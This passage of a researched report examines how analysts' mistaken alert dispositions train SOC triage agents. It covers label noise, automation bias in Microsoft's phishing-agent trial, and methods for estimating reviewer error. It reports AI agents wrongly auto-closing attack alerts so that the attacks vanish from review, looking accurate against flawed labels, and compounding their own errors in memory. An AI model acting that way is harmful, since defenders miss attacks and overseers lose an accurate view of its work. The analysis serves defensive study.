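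Five interns investigated in their own way, while the other five followed a 13-step process in four stages. They first checked whether the alert was relevant, given the rule and the customer's contract. They then looked for related alerts, examined the logs and the affected machine, and finally assessed the evidence for a successful attack.

The interns who followed the process were right 92% of the time, compared with 82% for the others, a difference of ten percentage points. Kersten and colleagues describe the first group as 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate assessment, but that figure is the ratio of the groups' odds of being right, which were 11.5 to 1 and about 4.6 to 1.

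All of that improvement came from the attack alerts. On harmless alerts, each group was right 53 times out of 56. On attack alerts, the interns using the process were right 39 times out of 44, and the others were right 29 times. The interns without the process therefore dismissed 34% of the attack alerts, although they were right on 82% of alerts overall. An agent that copied them perfectly would miss about a third of the attacks, even though its agreement rate would be 100%.

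Interns without the process each caught between 3 of 8 and 8 of 9 attack alerts. Each intern had too few attack alerts for the researchers to distinguish differences in skill from chance. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two groups at random. The first five recruits used the process and received extra training in it, and the next five formed the comparison group, so the training or differences between the recruits could explain part of the gain.

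### How much analysts agree

Two interns in each group judged every alert, so Kersten and colleagues could also measure how often colleagues reach the same decision. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of alerts on which two analysts agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each escalates. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Interns working in their own way scored 0.45, and those using the process scored 0.52. This difference was well within the margin of error, so although the process made interns more accurate, it did not clearly make them more consistent with each other.

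The correction for chance matters because most alerts are harmless. The interns without the process escalated in 47 of their 400 decisions, or about 12%. Two people who each escalated 12% of alerts at random would agree about 79% of the time. A kappa of 0.45 then corresponds to agreement on roughly 89% of alerts, mostly on ones that both interns dismissed. The published counts imply that at least one intern escalated about 35 of the 200 alerts and both escalated only about 12, so the outcome for an alert that looked suspicious to at least one intern depended heavily on who handled it.

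Analysts also reach decisions in different ways. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five interns at the same SOC to think aloud during 400 investigations. The 200 alerts had the same mix of categories as in the 2023 experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent. Two of the interns often worked through the four stages roughly in order. Another switched back and forth between logs and reputation checks, in one case eight times, after opening the wrong log.

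The interns looked at the logs and the affected machine in 97% of investigations, but considered the relevance of the rule in only 53% and related alerts in 48%. They took a median of eight actions on attack alerts and four on harmless ones, and often stopped as soon as they found one reason to dismiss. In 24 investigations, that reason was a "404" response, which means the requested page did not exist.

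An agent trained on such investigations would have no single method to imitate, and it could learn to skip steps that the interns skipped. Training data taken from logs of their searches would also lack some of their knowledge, because in 22% of investigations they relied on their memory of related alerts, such as how often a rule had fired before.

The researchers then built a tool that lists the four stages inside the SIEM and prepares some of the searches. Four other interns used it in 36 investigations, which covered 18 of the same alerts. They considered the rule's relevance in every investigation and related alerts in 89% of them. They needed fewer actions on attack alerts than the earlier group did. The study measured what the interns examined and how many actions they took, so it doesn't show whether the tool made their verdicts more accurate.

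### What is missing from live SOCs

No published study appears to measure how often analysts are wrong or disagree across the ordinary queue of a live SOC. The nearest evidence comes from experiments. In a 2024 experiment that Moosmann and colleagues compare with their own, four analysts each judged ten alerts and got 36 of the 40 decisions right. Three of the four mistakes were on alerts that deserved escalation. Sophos traced both incidents that AACT missed to mislabelled alerts, so such errors do occur in live work, but this doesn't establish how often.

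Figures without a traceable source fill this gap. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, compares its agent with tier-2 analysts. Under time pressure, these analysts supposedly detect 85–90% of real threats and reject 70–80% of false ones. The paper attributes these ranges to "SOC operational data" without naming a study. They may be roughly right, but they are too weak to support a claim that an agent outperforms people.

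The effect of fatigue is even less well measured. None of these experiments compared the same person's decisions early and late in a shift, or on quiet and busy days. Chen and colleagues write that cognitive overload directly degrades triage quality, a common view in the field, but there appears to be no published figure for how much an analyst's error rate rises with fatigue in a live SOC. A team therefore has no sound basis for discounting night-shift dispositions by a set amount.

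It isn't clear whether analysts do better in experiments or at work. They may take more care in an experiment because they know somebody will check their answers. But experienced staff at work, who know the network and can ask a colleague, may outperform interns working alone in an experiment.

### Why dispositions go wrong

Some mistakes are slips, such as reading the wrong log or selecting the wrong closure reason. The analyst would probably notice these on a second look. The experiments do not separate slips from errors of judgement, so the share of mistakes that are slips is unknown.

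In other cases, the analyst lacks evidence. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. One described a sudden surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told the SOC about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desks could not explain the traffic. Analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks depend on what each customer chooses to share, and some customers' network diagrams are classified.

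Evidence can also be available but hard to find. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, analysts often complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the equipment database. An agent with access to the same sources could retrieve such facts itself, but it could not find out about a change that nobody recorded.

Time pressure makes both problems worse. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals over thorough searches. Most participants in Moosmann and colleagues' test said they had too little time. But one of the three weakest performers used only 18 of the 30 minutes and didn't look at details such as addresses and domains, so more time would not have prevented every mistake.

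Analysts can also understand an alert but record it under a misleading closure category, for example by calling a benign positive a false positive. One interviewee saw many benign positives from a rule that correctly detects outdated versions of Java, at companies that choose to keep them. SOCs also define categories differently. In Moosmann and colleagues' test, one of the best performers attributed the quarantined script to a penetration test, and the study counts this alert as a true positive. Under Microsoft's definitions, a penetration test is a benign positive. An agent that learned from the records of SOCs with different definitions, without seeing those definitions, would receive contradictory labels.

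Shared blind spots are harder to notice because colleagues make the same mistake. In the 2023 experiment, an intern dismissed an alert about botnet traffic because the connection contained only ten packets, or units of data, and ten is "below 50". The SOC had no such limit for this kind of alert, but the researchers later learned that people there considered the number relevant to password-guessing attacks. Two interns also wrongly dismissed an alert based on a JA3 hash, a fingerprint of how a program sets up encrypted connections, because earlier JA3 alerts had usually been harmless. An intern using the structured process also believed that JA3 alerts are never interesting, but escalated this one after finding a related alert.

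Distrust of a tool can have the same effect on a whole team. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 breach of Target, a US retailer. A new detection tool found the attackers' malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. The researchers suggest the Minneapolis staff may have been sceptical of the tool.

Finally, analysts and organisations accept different amounts of risk. Interviewees at monitoring companies said that analysts escalate many doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines. Some of those companies later review the alarms with each customer to find out which ones the customer wants. Two customers can correctly give different answers about the same activity.

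### Error or difference of policy

Researchers disagree about this last cause. Chen and colleagues treat the dispositions in their data as a record of one company's priorities and risk tolerance, not as a universal truth. They attribute part of the inconsistency to differences among analysts, which REFINE is meant to merge into one standard for the whole organisation. Researchers who study label noise instead assume that each alert has a true class and that any disposition that differs from it is an error, whatever the analyst's reason.

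A blocked botnet connection, like the one in Moosmann and colleagues' test, can show when each view is right. Suppose security software stops a laptop from contacting a known botnet server. One analyst escalates the alert because the laptop is probably infected. Another closes it with the comment "blocked".

The second analyst may also think the laptop is infected, but know that the IT department automatically wipes any machine that triggers this alert. The two then agree about the facts and disagree only about whether the SOC needs to act. Chen and colleagues' view fits this situation, because neither analyst has made a factual mistake and a manager can settle the matter by choosing a rule.

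But the second analyst may believe that blocking the connection removed the threat. That is an error, because the block stopped the traffic but left the malware on the laptop. The label-noise view is correct in this case, and somebody should fix the disposition. If the team treated it as a legitimate standard, the agent would learn to leave infected machines alone.

The record is the same in both cases, down to the one-word comment. The team could show both analysts the full evidence, including what later happened to the laptop, and ask them to decide again. If they now agree, they probably first disagreed because of a mistake or a missing fact. If they still disagree, they are probably applying different standards, and the team has to choose between them because an agent cannot both escalate and dismiss the same alert.

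Consistent dispositions may reflect habit rather than a deliberate policy. If every analyst at a SOC dismissed JA3 alerts out of habit, the records would look as if the SOC had a firm standard, even though nobody had weighed the risk. Dispositions can also differ without any of them being wrong. If nine customers tolerate outdated Java and a tenth wants to hear about it, a majority vote across all their alerts would replace the tenth customer's correct labels with wrong ones.

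## How flawed labels become lasting errors in the agent

An agent that learns from an analyst's mistake may repeat it on similar alerts, and its own wrong verdicts can then become lessons for the next version. As an illustration, a hypothetical queue contains 10,000 alerts, 100 of them attacks. The analysts catch 80% of the attacks, a rate between those of the two groups of interns in Kersten and colleagues' study, and wrongly escalate 1% of the harmless alerts. They therefore escalate 80 attacks and 99 harmless alerts, and dismiss 20 attacks.

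### A perfect agent scores worse than a copy

Suppose the SOC grades three agents by how often they agree with these dispositions:

| Agent | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Agreement with analysts | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every disposition | 20 | 99 | 100% | 98.8% |
| Judges every alert correctly | 0 | 0 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Dismisses everything | 100 | 0 | 98.2% | 99.0% |

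The copy gets a perfect score although it misses 20 attacks. The perfect agent is marked wrong on all 119 of the analysts' mistakes, so it scores only 0.6 percentage points higher than a program that never escalates anything. Its measured recall is only 45%, because it escalates just 80 of the 179 alerts that the analysts escalated.

Informal impressions of accuracy can also be misleading. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) asked 225 people to rate fictional classifiers that sorted shoppers' sentences about laptops and jackets. People rated a flawless classifier as less accurate when some sentences were ambiguous than when all were clear. Wrong answers also lowered a classifier's rating less on ambiguous sentences than on easy ones. Analysts who judge an agent by how it handles difficult alerts may similarly mark down correct verdicts and overlook wrong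 ones.

### Random, class-dependent and pattern-dependent noise

An agent can copy analysts' mistakes on new alerts only if something about the alerts predicts those mistakes. Researchers therefore classify label noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on.

With random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose the analysts judged every alert correctly but selected the wrong closure reason on 1.2% of them. They would again make about 119 mistakes, but only one or so would be on an attack. Nothing in the alerts would show which labels were wrong, so an agent that learned the usual answer for each kind of alert would ignore most of the mistakes. According to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), classifiers generally tolerate such noise up to a tipping point, which is 50% for two classes. They still need enough examples,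 and attacks are so rare in this queue that more than half of the alerts labelled as attacks would be harmless.

Class-dependent noise affects attacks and harmless alerts at different rates, as in the original example. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula for its effect. Let p be the true probability that an alert is an attack, a the share of attacks that analysts dismiss, and b the share of harmless alerts that they escalate. The probability q that an analyst escalates the alert is then

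q = (1 − a) × p + b × (1 − p)

An agent that follows the majority of analysts escalates when q is above 0.5. Solving for p gives the true probability at which this happens:

p > (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b) = (0.5 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.01) ≈ 0.62

The noise has moved the agent's decision threshold from 0.50 to about 0.62. The agent still escalates all unmistakable attacks, because analysts escalate 80% of them. But if an ambiguous kind of alert is an attack 55% of the time, analysts will escalate only about 44% of those alerts, and the agent will dismiss them all.

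A SOC would normally want to escalate well below a probability of one half. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, calculate the threshold from the costs of the two errors:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.09, and the noise in the example would raise it only to 0.10. If it costs 100 times as much, the threshold is just under 0.01. Analysts escalate even plainly harmless alerts 1% of the time, so an agent that had learned their behaviour exactly would score every alert above that threshold and escalate the whole queue. The same mistakes can make an agent too lax or too cautious, depending on the threshold the SOC sets.

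Class-dependent noise doesn't change the order in which a well-trained model ranks alerts. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a physics paper on the same problem, points out that the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. But a team needs to know the error rates a and b to correct the threshold. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that a learner can do without these rates only when the two classes are equal in size. Attacks and harmless alerts are far from equal in number, and SOCs rarely know their analysts' error rates.

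With pattern-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake depends on the alert's features. Menon and colleagues show that a model can still learn the right ranking if analysts err most often on truly ambiguous alerts and some further conditions hold. The noise is more dangerous when analysts usually mislabel a recognisable kind of attack.

Suppose 30 of the 100 attacks use a technique that looks like routine administration. Analysts dismiss 18 of these (60%) and miss only two of the other 70, so their overall recall is still 80%. An agent that follows the majority learns that alerts of this kind are harmless and dismisses all 30, so its recall on this technique is zero, compared with 40% for the analysts.

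Even so, this agent would score well. If it copied none of the analysts' other mistakes, its true accuracy would be 99.7%, compared with 98.8% for the analysts, even though it would miss ten more attacks than they did. It would also agree with the analysts on 98.87% of alerts, slightly more than the 98.81% for a perfect agent.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) states that the best classifier stays the same under noise only if the correct label remains the most common one for every kind of case. That condition fails here because analysts escalated only 12 of the 30 attacks. A low threshold would avoid the problem in this example, because the analysts escalated 40% of these attacks. REFINE's recall constraint could have the same effect, because it covers the 12 they caught. Neither safeguard would help if the analysts had dismissed all 30.

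### Missed attacks that nobody labels

Now suppose the SOC lets the majority-following agent close alerts by itself. It closes 9,930, including the 30 attacks that use the misjudged technique, and passes 70 to the analysts. Previously, the analysts caught 12 of the 30, and any of those catches could have led someone to question the earlier dismissals, but now nobody sees the technique.

The next version of the agent will have even less to learn from if developers train it only on alerts that analysts reviewed, because the technique will be absent from the training data. If they also include the automatically closed alerts as harmless examples, they will add 30 attacks with the wrong label. Meanwhile, recall measured on reviewed alerts will be 100%, because the agent escalated every attack among them.

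*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) shows that such attacks can disappear completely. The researchers had the correct answers for their test alerts, so they could check what an LLM had closed. One model closed 31 attack alerts, which left 17 attack cases with no open alert. Allowing the model to close an alert only when it was highly confident kept an alert open in just six of those 17 cases. Running the model again might not have exposed the mistakes. When the researchers repeated the triage with the model's randomness turned off, they got the same verdict on all 169 alerts.

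Labels can be missing for the same reason wherever people review only some of the alerts. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) describes investigators who reviewed alerts from a set of rules and, for five months, also reviewed 173 alerts from a new model. The model's alerts led them to 23 real cases of abuse, 19 of which the high-priority rules had missed. Those 19 were about a fifth of all the cases they confirmed in that period. A classifier trained only on labels from the rule alerts they reviewed would have had no examples of them.

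The two studies support the claim that unreviewed alerts can hide attacks. But neither followed an agent through repeated rounds of auto-closure and retraining, so the claim that each round makes the next agent worse is still an inference.

### Reviewers who see the verdict first

An analyst who reviews the agent's dismissals may not label them independently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. If the analyst accepts a wrong verdict from the agent, the software records it as a human disposition, and the feedback then appears to confirm the agent's mistake.

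The strongest evidence from security comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the agent's verdicts and could read its explanations, while a control group worked without it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added errors by giving malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict and a plausible explanation. Each analyst received one such email. Bono also told the analysts who had the agent that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

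Analysts who saw the wrong verdict missed 46% of these malicious emails, compared with 17% in the control group. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Of the analysts who saw one, 54% accepted it, and 48% of the control group made the same mistake without the agent. The group with the agent also saw the emails in a different order, with those it called malicious first, which may explain part of the difference in misses. In triage, a bias towards missing malicious emails is worse than one towards false alarms, because it makes wrong dismissals less likely to come to light.

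Following the agent was still sensible most of the time. Analysts correctly cleared 86% of the emails the agent had rightly called harmless, compared with 65% in the control group. In a queue with 19 such emails and one attack that the agent wrongly cleared, that means about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks. Following the agent is therefore worthwhile unless a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which it easily could.

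Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reviewing emails the agent has called harmless, since they tend to agree with it. Microsoft's product closes such emails without review. But the control group caught 83% of the wrongly cleared emails, which suggests review could be useful if analysts could not see the agent's verdict.

The trial did not feed the analysts' answers back into the agent, so it tested only the first half of the loop. The second half depends on how a product uses dispositions. Elastic's one-click closure, for example, turns agreement with the agent into a closed case that later alerts can retrieve. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) describes a more automatic system, in which analysts can add or correct labels on a dashboard that shows a classifier's results. Each day, the software compares the classifier with all stored labels and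 retrains it if its accuracy falls below 90%. The same labels are used to train and test the classifier. If analysts adopted its wrong verdicts, its measured accuracy would rise, and the software might not retrain it when it should.

A written explanation may not make analysts more critical of AI output. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept the output of less accurate systems if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested 12 analysts and 12 students on simulated alerts with AI recommendations. They read plain-language explanations quickly, and novices in particular sometimes accepted them uncritically. Participants made the right decision 71% of the time with these explanations, compared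 with 82% when they saw a confidence bar with an optional explanation underneath. The study was small, and because it had no group without AI, it can't show how much the recommendations themselves misled people.

In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC practitioners ranked over-reliance on LLMs as a greater concern than hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The paper proposes experiments comparing junior and senior analysts, with and without an LLM, under time pressure.

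Studies of other experts show that AI advice can both cause and correct errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. In another 29, the AI helped them correct a mistake. The 7% is not comparable with Bono's 46%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

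The safety report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Elastic's one-click closure creates a similar imbalance in effort.

Some evidence also suggests that skilled people are less susceptible to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. Much of the evidence for the bias came from online workers doing tasks they had no stake in. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. After adjustment for other differences, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following wrong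 AI advice. But Bono's participants, who were professional analysts doing a realistic task for pay that depended partly on accuracy, still missed many more attacks when the agent was wrong.

Using a second LLM as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight LLMs as graders. Seven gave lower scores when the material included a note about an earlier attempt and its score, though the effect was weakest for code reviews. An LLM that sees the agent's verdict before checking an alert may therefore not give an independent opinion.

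### How one mistake becomes many precedents

A system that retrieves past cases can multiply a single mistake. Suppose an analyst wrongly dismisses the first alert about a new attack technique. When the technique appears again, the agent retrieves that dismissal and dismisses the second alert, and the software stores the new verdict too. After ten alerts, the store holds ten dismissals, but only the first reflects a person's independent judgement.

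Ten independent judgements are much stronger evidence than one judgement copied nine times. In the example queue, analysts dismiss 99% of harmless alerts and 20% of attacks, so one independent dismissal divides the odds that an alert is an attack by about five. Ten independent dismissals of the same activity would divide the odds by nearly nine million, while one dismissal and nine copies would still divide them by only about five. An agent that looks at the percentage of past cases closed as harmless would treat both histories the same, because the figure is 100% in each.

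Xiong and colleagues' experiments show this kind of error spreading, though more clearly outside security. Their driving agent succeeded 32.5% of the time when it stored everything it did, compared with 40.5% when it used only a small fixed store of correct examples. For their medical-records agent, the rates were 13.0% and 16.9%. Storing only answers that passed a check against the truth raised success to 50.9% for driving and 38.9% for medical records. For the network-intrusion agent described earlier, storing everything made almost no difference.

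To test whether the agent's own past errors were responsible, the researchers also ran a version of the driving agent that retrieved the same past tasks but with the correct answers instead of its own. The version with its own answers did worse from early on, and the gap grew as it stored more of them. In another test, the researchers put errors into the agent's initial store and added nothing afterwards. Its performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks, so a bad starting set can do harm even when the agent doesn't store its own answers.

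Rules that an agent writes for itself can spread errors less directly. Deleting a faulty rule leaves the records it influenced unchanged, and Wang and colleagues point out that an LLM can later derive a new rule with the same error from those records. In four comparisons on household and shopping tasks, agents did 3.3 to 28 percentage points better when they discarded written guidance after each task than when they kept it. Wang and colleagues also found statistical links between flawed rules and later ones, but they say these links don't prove causation.

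Someone could also corrupt the feedback on purpose, a possibility that Chen and colleagues exclude from REFINE's assumptions.

### What happens to reviewers' skill

An agent that closes most alerts also changes which alerts analysts practise on. If the copying agent in the example closed everything it dismissed, the analysts' queue would shrink from 10,000 alerts to 179, and the share of attacks in it would rise from 1% to 45%. The analysts would get much less practice at recognising ordinary activity, and none on the attacks that the agent misses. If their judgement got worse as a result, the labels they gave the agent would get worse too.

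The effect may not be entirely negative. In Bono's trial, analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on each malicious email, so an agent could give people more practice on real attacks. Tier-1 analysts who no longer have to clear routine alerts could also learn more demanding work.

Direct evidence from SOCs is mostly opinion. In a survey by Swimlane, which sells security automation, 24% of SOC analysts felt that AI had limited their ability to build skills, Infosecurity Magazine reports. In a poll by Strike48, a security company that sells agents, 42% of respondents were retraining tier-1 analysts to supervise agents. These analysts will need to recognise mistakes in work they do less often themselves. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that automating ticket triage and log analysis removes the training ground for future senior staff, but it doesn't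 measure the effect.

The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 medical study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI, down from 28.4% before. However, the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill.

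*Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. This is relevant to junior analysts, who may never triage a full queue unaided. However, it is only indirect evidence about SOCs, and no published study appears to show that analysts give worse labels after working with a triage agent.

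A SOC may also have little short-term reason to preserve these skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) notes that involving a person who performs worse than the AI reduces output now but maintains skills the firm needs if the AI fails. The more reliable the agent becomes, the harder it is to justify that loss of output from day to day.

### When averaging makes the agent better than its teachers

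An agent can outperform every analyst who labels its data if the analysts make different mistakes and the agent learns their most common answer. *Transcendence* (2024) demonstrated this with a model trained on chess games by players below a certain rating. The model played better than any of them, but only at a low temperature, a setting that makes it choose its most probable move almost every time. The paper explains this as a form of majority vote, in which the players' individual mistakes cancel out.

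The same effect could help with triage. If five analysts each independently catch 80% of attacks, their majority vote will catch 94%. But on the technique that analysts recognise only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five will catch only 32%, and with more analysts the figure falls towards zero. Averaging strengthens whichever answer is more common, so it helps only where analysts are right more often than wrong.

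*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives two further conditions: the experts' errors must be uncorrelated, and later cases must fall within the range of those the model learned from. Slips such as a wrong click can be uncorrelated, but habits that a whole team shares, such as dismissing JA3 alerts, cannot. The second condition fails when a new attack technique or a new program appears.

A deployed agent can also make label errors more correlated over time. If ten analysts all see the agent's wrong verdict before deciding, their labels are no longer independent, and auto-closure narrows the range of alerts they label. Dispositions recorded before the agent was deployed are therefore the most useful for averaging, but they are also the oldest and most likely to be out of date.

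## Finding and correcting flawed feedback

A mistaken disposition is easiest to fix while the analyst is still recording it, because the evidence is on the screen and no agent has trained on the disposition yet. The experiment with the 13-step process suggests that a fixed triage procedure can prevent some mistakes. Later checks take more work, and each misses certain kinds of mistakes.

### Recording feedback clearly

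Analysts may have to use a single closure category to record both whether the activity was malicious and whether the SOC needed to act. In the earlier example of the blocked botnet connection, separate fields would let an analyst record that the laptop was infected but that the alert needed no escalation, so the feedback would not teach the agent that botnet traffic is harmless. The team also has to write down what each category covers, such as whether a penetration test counts as a true positive. Separate fields and written definitions do not help if the analyst misunderstands the alert.

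An "unsure" option, like Sentinel's "undetermined", keeps guesses out of the reference labels, but not errors that analysts are confident about. If the team discards the alerts marked unsure, the agent learns from an easier set than the one it will have to triage. Sending those alerts to a second reviewer takes time but produces labels for the hardest cases.

A correction should also come with evidence. *AI Decision Review Guidelines*, a published procedure for checking AI triage, includes a form where the reviewer records the corrected outcome, a reason (preferably from a fixed list), their confidence in the correction, and any facts the AI lacked or misread. Adding a link to the relevant log entry or equipment record would let another person check the reason. Without that link, the form may just collect more wrong explanations, like many of those in Moosmann and colleagues' test.

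### Approving a correction before it becomes a rule

A correction to one alert can take effect at once, but a general rule affects many alerts, so someone other than its author should approve it. Semgrep requires this for memories created by non-administrators. Under the guidelines, designated staff analyse the collected feedback every week or month and then update the documents that the AI reads. The drawback is that the agent may repeat the mistake until they approve the change.

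A specific rule can still be wrong. One of Microsoft's examples of well-written feedback classifies any email as phishing if its subject contains a request for a billing transaction. An agent can easily test that condition, but the rule is right only at a company that never sends or receives legitimate requests of this kind. The approver may have to ask the finance department whether that is the case.

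The approver can also run the agent on past alerts with and without the proposed rule and read the cases where the verdict changes. If the rule would have closed the alert for a confirmed attack, it is too broad. This test cannot show whether the rule would close alerts for undiscovered attacks, because the records list them as harmless.

### Second reviewers who decide blind

A second analyst can catch mistakes that the first missed. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, analysts dismissed 20 of the 100 attacks and 9,801 of the 9,900 harmless alerts. An alert with one "benign" label therefore has a 20 / 9,821 chance of being an attack, or 0.20%. If a second analyst has the same error rates and errs independently, about 4 attacks and 9,703 harmless alerts will get two "benign" labels. An alert with two "benign" labels therefore has about a 0.04% chance of being an attack.

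The two analysts would disagree on about 228 alerts, 32 of them attacks, and a senior analyst could decide those cases. The four attacks that both dismissed would not reach the senior analyst. At 15 minutes per alert, the second review would take 2,500 hours, so most teams could do it only for a sample.

It is a strong assumption that two analysts make mistakes independently. Suppose again that 30 of the attacks use a technique that analysts dismiss 60% of the time. Two analysts would then both dismiss about 11 attacks instead of four, and two "benign" labels would leave a 0.11% chance of attack. If the second analyst repeated every mistake the first made on attacks, the chance would stay at about 0.2%, and the second review would reveal no missed attacks.

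The reviewer also has to decide without seeing the AI's verdict, because wrong verdicts misled many analysts in Bono's phishing trial. Anyone who opens the original incident can see what Microsoft's agent decided, because the agent assigns the alert to itself, tags the incident, changes the classification and resolves false alarms. To hide the verdict, a team could copy the raw evidence into a separate review queue without those fields.

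When two labels differ, the senior analyst should see the evidence and both written reasons, preferably without the names. The record should keep the original labels and the final decision, because the team needs them to estimate error rates. It should also show whether the dispute came from a factual mistake or a difference in policy. A senior analyst can still share the team's blind spots, so the final decisions can be consistent and still wrong.

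### Estimating each reviewer's error rates

If several people label the same alerts, a team can estimate how often each person is wrong without knowing the right answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the method for errors in patient records. The model gives each reviewer a separate error rate for each true class. In triage, these rates are the share of attacks a reviewer dismisses and the share of harmless alerts they escalate.

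The difficulty is circular, because the true classes would reveal the error rates, and the error rates would help reveal the true classes. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm handles this by alternating between the two, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

1. Start with a rough guess at each alert's class, such as the majority vote.
2. Estimate the base rate and each reviewer's error rates from those guesses.
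3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each alert is an attack.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, let π be the base rate. The calculation is

A = π × (each reviewer's chance of giving their label to an attack, multiplied together)

H = (1 − π) × (each reviewer's chance of giving their label to a harmless alert, multiplied together)

probability of attack = A / (A + H)

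For example, suppose Anna catches 95% of attacks, while Ben and Carl each catch 60%. All three escalate 1% of harmless alerts, and 1% of alerts are attacks. Anna escalates an alert that Ben and Carl dismiss. A majority vote would call it harmless, but the model gives

A = 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.00152

H = 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.00970

and so a 13.5% probability of attack. With the 9% escalation threshold from the earlier cost example, Anna's lone vote is enough. If all three caught 80% of attacks, the probability would be only 3.2%.

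Two reviewers are too few for this method. Their labels can combine in four ways, which gives three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each reviewer). Three reviewers give seven proportions for seven unknowns. The shared sample must also contain enough attacks. At a base rate of 1%, 500 alerts would contain about five attacks, far too few to estimate anyone's recall, so the team should add suspicious alerts or known attacks.

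The main weakness is again the assumption of independence. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) formally states the two assumptions, that a reviewer's behaviour stays constant and that reviewers' errors are independent given the true class. Fatigue would break the first assumption, and a shared habit breaks the second. If every reviewer dismisses JA3 alerts, the model treats their agreement as strong evidence that the alerts are harmless and rates all the reviewers as accurate.

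An extension called GLAD also estimates how difficult each alert is. The chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the reviewer's ability and β is how easy the alert is. For a reviewer with an α of 2, the chance is 98% when β is 2 and 60% when β is 0.2. GLAD can therefore give less weight to agreement on hard alerts. But it learns which alerts are hard mainly from disagreement, so an attack that everyone dismisses looks easy.

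A team short of reviewers could use the agent as an additional reviewer. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes this variant, in which a classifier's predictions count as another person's labels. This is risky in triage because an agent that learned from the analysts will share some of their mistakes, and the method would count its agreement with them as independent support.

### Correcting for known error rates in training

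After estimating the error rates, a team can allow for them when it trains a model's weights. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is larger when the model's output is worse. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) changes the loss so that, on average, training on flawed labels gives the same result as training on true ones.

As before, let a be the share of attacks that analysts dismiss and b the share of harmless alerts that they escalate. L(attack) is the ordinary loss if the alert is an attack, and L(harmless) is the loss if it is harmless. The corrected loss is

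- for an alert that analysts escalated: [(1 − b) × L(attack) − a × L(harmless)] / (1 − a − b)
- for an alert that analysts dismissed: [(1 − a) × L(harmless) − b × L(attack)] / (1 − a − b)

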